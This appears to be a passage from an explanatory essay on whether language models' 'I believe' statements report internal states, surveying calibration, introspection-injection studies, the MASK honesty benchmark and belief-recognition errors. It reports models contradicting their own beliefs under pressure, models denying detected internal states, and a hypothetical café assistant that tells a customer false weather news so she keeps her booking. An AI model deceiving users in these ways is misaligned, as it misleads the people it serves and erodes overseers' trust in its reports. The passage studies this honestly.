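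The continuation reading is the hardest to rule out, because a model that imitates a careful forecaster well enough will bet and reason like one. Testing the model in a fresh conversation or after a role ends is more informative, because the text that sustained the imitation is gone. More than one reading can be correct. A model might commit itself while playing a character, or give a graded report on one occasion and a stock phrase on another.

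### Confidence and accuracy

A statement can report a graded state only if the model has one. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) provided early evidence that large models have graded states that are a guide to the truth. The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. About 65% of the answers to which a well-calibrated model gives a probability of 0.65 are right. Models also did encouragingly well at judging the probability that their own answers to open questions were true. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question, but these predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

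A model's confidence figures can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones. This happens if a model gets 65 of 100 questions right and states 65% confidence every time. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

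*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. The study used GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions and a small version of GPT-4o on trivia, and calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities. In the first set of experiments, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations, without the probabilities, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the readers' estimates did, with discrimination scores of 0.75 to 0.78 compared with 0.59 or 0.60. Readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

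In the second set, the models had to write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of an answer, regardless of the probability they gave it. Another 179 people read these explanations and were more confident in an answer when the wording was more confident. Longer explanations also made them more confident, but didn't help them pick out the right answers. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's probability, readers' confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

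The first result counts against the graded-report reading of these models' ordinary explanations, because the probabilities contained information that readers could not get from the words. It doesn't favour one of the other readings over the rest, since a model that signalled a threshold, made a commitment or just continued the text would also leave out the degree of belief. The second result fits the continuation reading, because an instruction could make a model write either "I am sure" or "I am not sure" about the same answer. But people can also write either sentence when told to, and this does not make their spontaneous statements meaningless. Models can sometimes state their degree of belief when asked. When Yamin and colleagues asked for numbers, the strongest models' answers predicted their medical decisions fairly well.

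A model may consistently give a probability that is inaccurate. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), GPT-4.1 predicted how well learners would do on individual steps of their work. Its probabilities were too high by 0.33 on average, or by 0.47 when it had more context, and had almost no correlation with the learners' results. Yet its predictions were fairly consistent between runs, with a correlation of about 0.77. The model was predicting other people's performance rather than judging its own answers, but the results show that repeating a question tests only whether the model's answer is stable.

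### Access to one's own states

A model can give well-calibrated confidence figures without consulting its own state. It may have learned that assistants are usually right about capital cities and often wrong about obscure footballers, which an outsider could learn as well. Philosophers say people have privileged access to their own minds if they can know them in a way that nobody else can. A model would show something similar if it described itself better than an observer with the same evidence about its behaviour could.

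Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations. It predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour did. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a model could achieve this by simulating its own response, without any representation of its own states. They accept that such a model would have privileged access, but think that introspection in a strong sense requires more.

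Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested models without special training. According to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they compared models' judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities the models gave to sentences. A model's judgements tracked its own probabilities no better than those of other models. The same comparison would work for Ana's assistant. If "I believe it will rain" reports the assistant's own 0.65, its statements about the weather should follow its own measure more closely than they follow another model's.

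Language models seem able to report graded states after training. Singh and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give randomly generated weights to the features that determined a classification. The models could then report those weights accurately, but they may have been relying on stored knowledge about themselves rather than monitoring what they were doing at the time.

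Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, took a more direct approach by changing a model's internal state and asking whether it detected the change. He recorded the model's activity for a word such as "bread", subtracted the average for other words, and added the resulting pattern to the model's activity while it answered a question about injected thoughts. An answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best setting, and made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything but said in the same answer that the ocean remained calm.

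Lindsey lists four requirements for introspective awareness. A model's report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes. That dependence must be internal, so inferring the state from the model's earlier output does not count. The model must also represent the state as its own before reporting it. Lindsey says he has not directly shown that models meet this last requirement.

Another of Lindsey's experiments bears on the commitment reading, because someone who makes a commitment should be able to tell it from a slip of the tongue. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and then asked the model about it. The model usually described the word as an accident, but it was more likely to accept the word as intended if he had also injected the pattern for "bread" into its earlier activity. The model therefore seems to use its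 earlier internal activity to decide which words were its own, which also means an experimenter can make it accept a word it never chose.

Singh and colleagues doubt that language models' reports of injected thoughts are specifically about injections. They could not test Lindsey's version of Claude, so they used open models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. They added a condition in which they left the model's internal activity alone and put an instruction such as "You are obsessed with X" in the text. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's main result, often classified these trials as injections. The models still failed to tell the two kinds of manipulation apart when the question offered manipulated text as a third option, so they may only have noticed that something was unusual.

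Singh and colleagues also re-examined a study of beliefs by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who gave models false information, such as that Rome is the capital of France. They measured how strongly the models' internal activity favoured the remembered answer and how strongly it favoured the false one. After seeing 30 examples, a model had to say whether the strength in a new case was low, medium or high. But a simple classifier did as well given only the model's initial encoding of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". On one measure, the classifier was right 57% of the time and Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time. Success at this task therefore does not show that a model can tell how strongly it believes something.

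In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment on two larger open models with 821 concepts. At the most favourable layer, Qwen3 235B reported an injection in 54% of the trials that produced a usable answer, but it named the right concept in at most 14% at any layer. Three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". The model could detect an injection without identifying the concept, and a report of a belief is of little use if it gets the content wrong.

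Training and role also affect these reports. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B, before its training as an assistant, claimed to detect injections in 42% of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. The assistant version made no false claims. In another family of models, the ability to tell the difference appeared when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The assistant version of Gemma did best in its usual role. It could still detect injections when the speakers' roles were reversed or removed, but it falsely reported injections when playing a character in a story.

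These results are mixed, as *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes. They show that some self-reports depend on internal states, so graded reports and threshold signals remain possible. But detecting the concept of bread is different from reporting a belief about bread. The effect of role partly fits the continuation reading, although a model that only wrote what suited the assistant would have no basis for reporting an injection when one occurred.

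### Statements under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) tested whether 30 models would contradict their own answers when a situation gave them a reason to. It used 1,500 scenarios, some of which required the model to write text for other people, such as a press statement. In most scenarios, the paper also asked the model about the relevant fact three times in neutral terms, and added two indirect questions for yes-or-no claims. It treated a consistent set of neutral answers as the model's belief, and counted a statement under pressure as a lie if it contradicted that belief.

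By this definition, Grok 2 lied in 63% of scenarios, GPT-4o in 45% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. In the rest, models were honest, evaded the question or had no consistent belief. GPT-4o was openly honest in only 22% of scenarios. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for later ones.

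Chance also affected whether a model's statement matched its belief. When Ren and colleagues ran each scenario ten times, GPT-4o contradicted its belief at least once in 63% of the scenarios. So in many scenarios, its statements matched its belief in some runs but not others.

The neutral answers stayed the same across several questions, which is evidence against a version of the continuation reading in which each wording produces its own answer. The statements made under pressure changed with the situation, as the continuation reading predicts, but a press officer with firm beliefs might also say whatever her employer needed. The benchmark cannot distinguish between graded reports, thresholds and commitments, because it records what a model affirms but not how strongly the model leans that way or what it would do as a result.

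Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o afterwards, in words meant to take it out of its role, whether what it had said was true. Its answers agreed with their classification in 84% of cases. We would expect this if the model had a view all along and returned to it, but it may instead have checked the earlier statement against what it knew, as it could with anyone else's statement.

### Errors about "I believe"

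A model can also misunderstand the words "I believe" when a user writes them. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur et al., 2024) studied whether models can distinguish belief, knowledge and fact. The version published in 2025 covered 24 models and 13,000 questions, based on 1,000 true and false sentences. In one task, a user says that she believes something and asks whether she believes it. The correct answer is yes, even if the belief is false.

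According to Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, GPT-4o correctly recognised 98.2% of users' true beliefs but only 64.4% of their false ones. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The models tended to correct the user instead of acknowledging the belief. On average, newer models recognised 95% of the false beliefs of characters such as Mary, but only 62.6% of those that users expressed as "I believe". Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that newer models were almost as accurate on Mary's false beliefs as on her true ones, but that a gap remained for the user's beliefs.

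One explanation is that a model answers "Do I believe this?" by considering whether the claim is true, as people often do. When Ana is asked whether she believes it will rain, she thinks about the sky, not her mind. This method works only for one's own beliefs. If a model uses it when Ana asks what it believes, its "I believe it will rain" is a conclusion about the weather. That fits the commitment reading better than the idea that the model introspected and reported a degree of belief. A simpler explanation is that training taught the models to correct users' mistakes, in which case we would learn nothing about the models' own statements of belief.

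Changing the question from "Do I believe" to "Do I really believe" lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs from 94.2% to 63.6%. The continuation reading predicts such sensitivity to wording, though "really" also invites doubt in ordinary English. All these questions concern the user's belief, so they provide at most indirect evidence about what a model means when it writes "I believe" on its own behalf.

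### Mismatch and lying

Ana's assistant says it believes it will rain, which is consistent with its internal measure because 0.65 favours rain. "It will definitely rain" would not match the measure because it sounds more confident than 0.65, and "I believe it will stay dry" would contradict it, but neither statement would necessarily be a lie.

The measure of a model's credence may be wrong. Probes have failed on sentences as simple as negations, and the four measures can disagree, so a researcher might find a contradiction with one measure that disappears with another.

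The statement and the measure may also be about different kinds of states. Ana has adopted rain as a premise, so she says "It will rain" even though her credence is 0.63, and nobody would call her a liar. If the assistant has done the same, its unqualified statement need not match the measure. Ana could still be misled about the assistant's confidence, as the people in Steyvers's experiments often were.

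When a language model appears to state a belief, it may instead be writing dialogue, playing a role such as a holiday rep, or drafting a message for someone else. A speechwriter who writes "I have always loved this town" for a candidate is not telling voters about herself. The model's sentence may also be a slip produced by random sampling.

A model could also be sincerely wrong about itself. Lederman and Mahowald looked inside models that had denied detecting an injected thought. In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" over "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an injection, but later layers suppressed the "yes". *Latent Introspection* (2026) also reports signs of detection in models' output probabilities, but accepts that reading an injected concept from these probabilities may show only that the injection still has an effect, not that the model recognises it.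 The denials may reflect training rather than deliberate concealment, since training can teach a model to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the internal pattern behind Gemma's refusals, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose only from 0% to 7.3%.

Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes and is meant to be accepted as true. They measured whether statements differed from beliefs. They tried to build the intention to be believed into their scenarios, but did not check for it. To call a particular statement a lie, one would need evidence of both the difference and the intention, and evidence that the model was speaking for itself.

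Suppose Ana has booked a garden table at a café whose assistant runs on a language model. She asks the assistant about Saturday's weather, and it writes, "I believe it will stay dry." But when the manager asks in several different ways, the assistant says that rain is likely. It also orders covers for the furniture and moves other guests indoors. Researchers find that altering a single internal state changes both what the assistant tells the manager and what it orders. This would be good evidence that the assistant believes it will rain, despite what it told Ana.

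To find out why the model told Ana something else, researchers could change one detail at a time and see what it tells her. Suppose it promises dry weather only while she is still free to cancel, and mentions the rain once she can no longer get a refund. The best explanation would be that it wants her to believe something false so that she will keep her booking, and it would be reasonable to say that it lied. If it promises everyone dry weather because the manager's instructions include that sentence, the manager may be the one who is lying.
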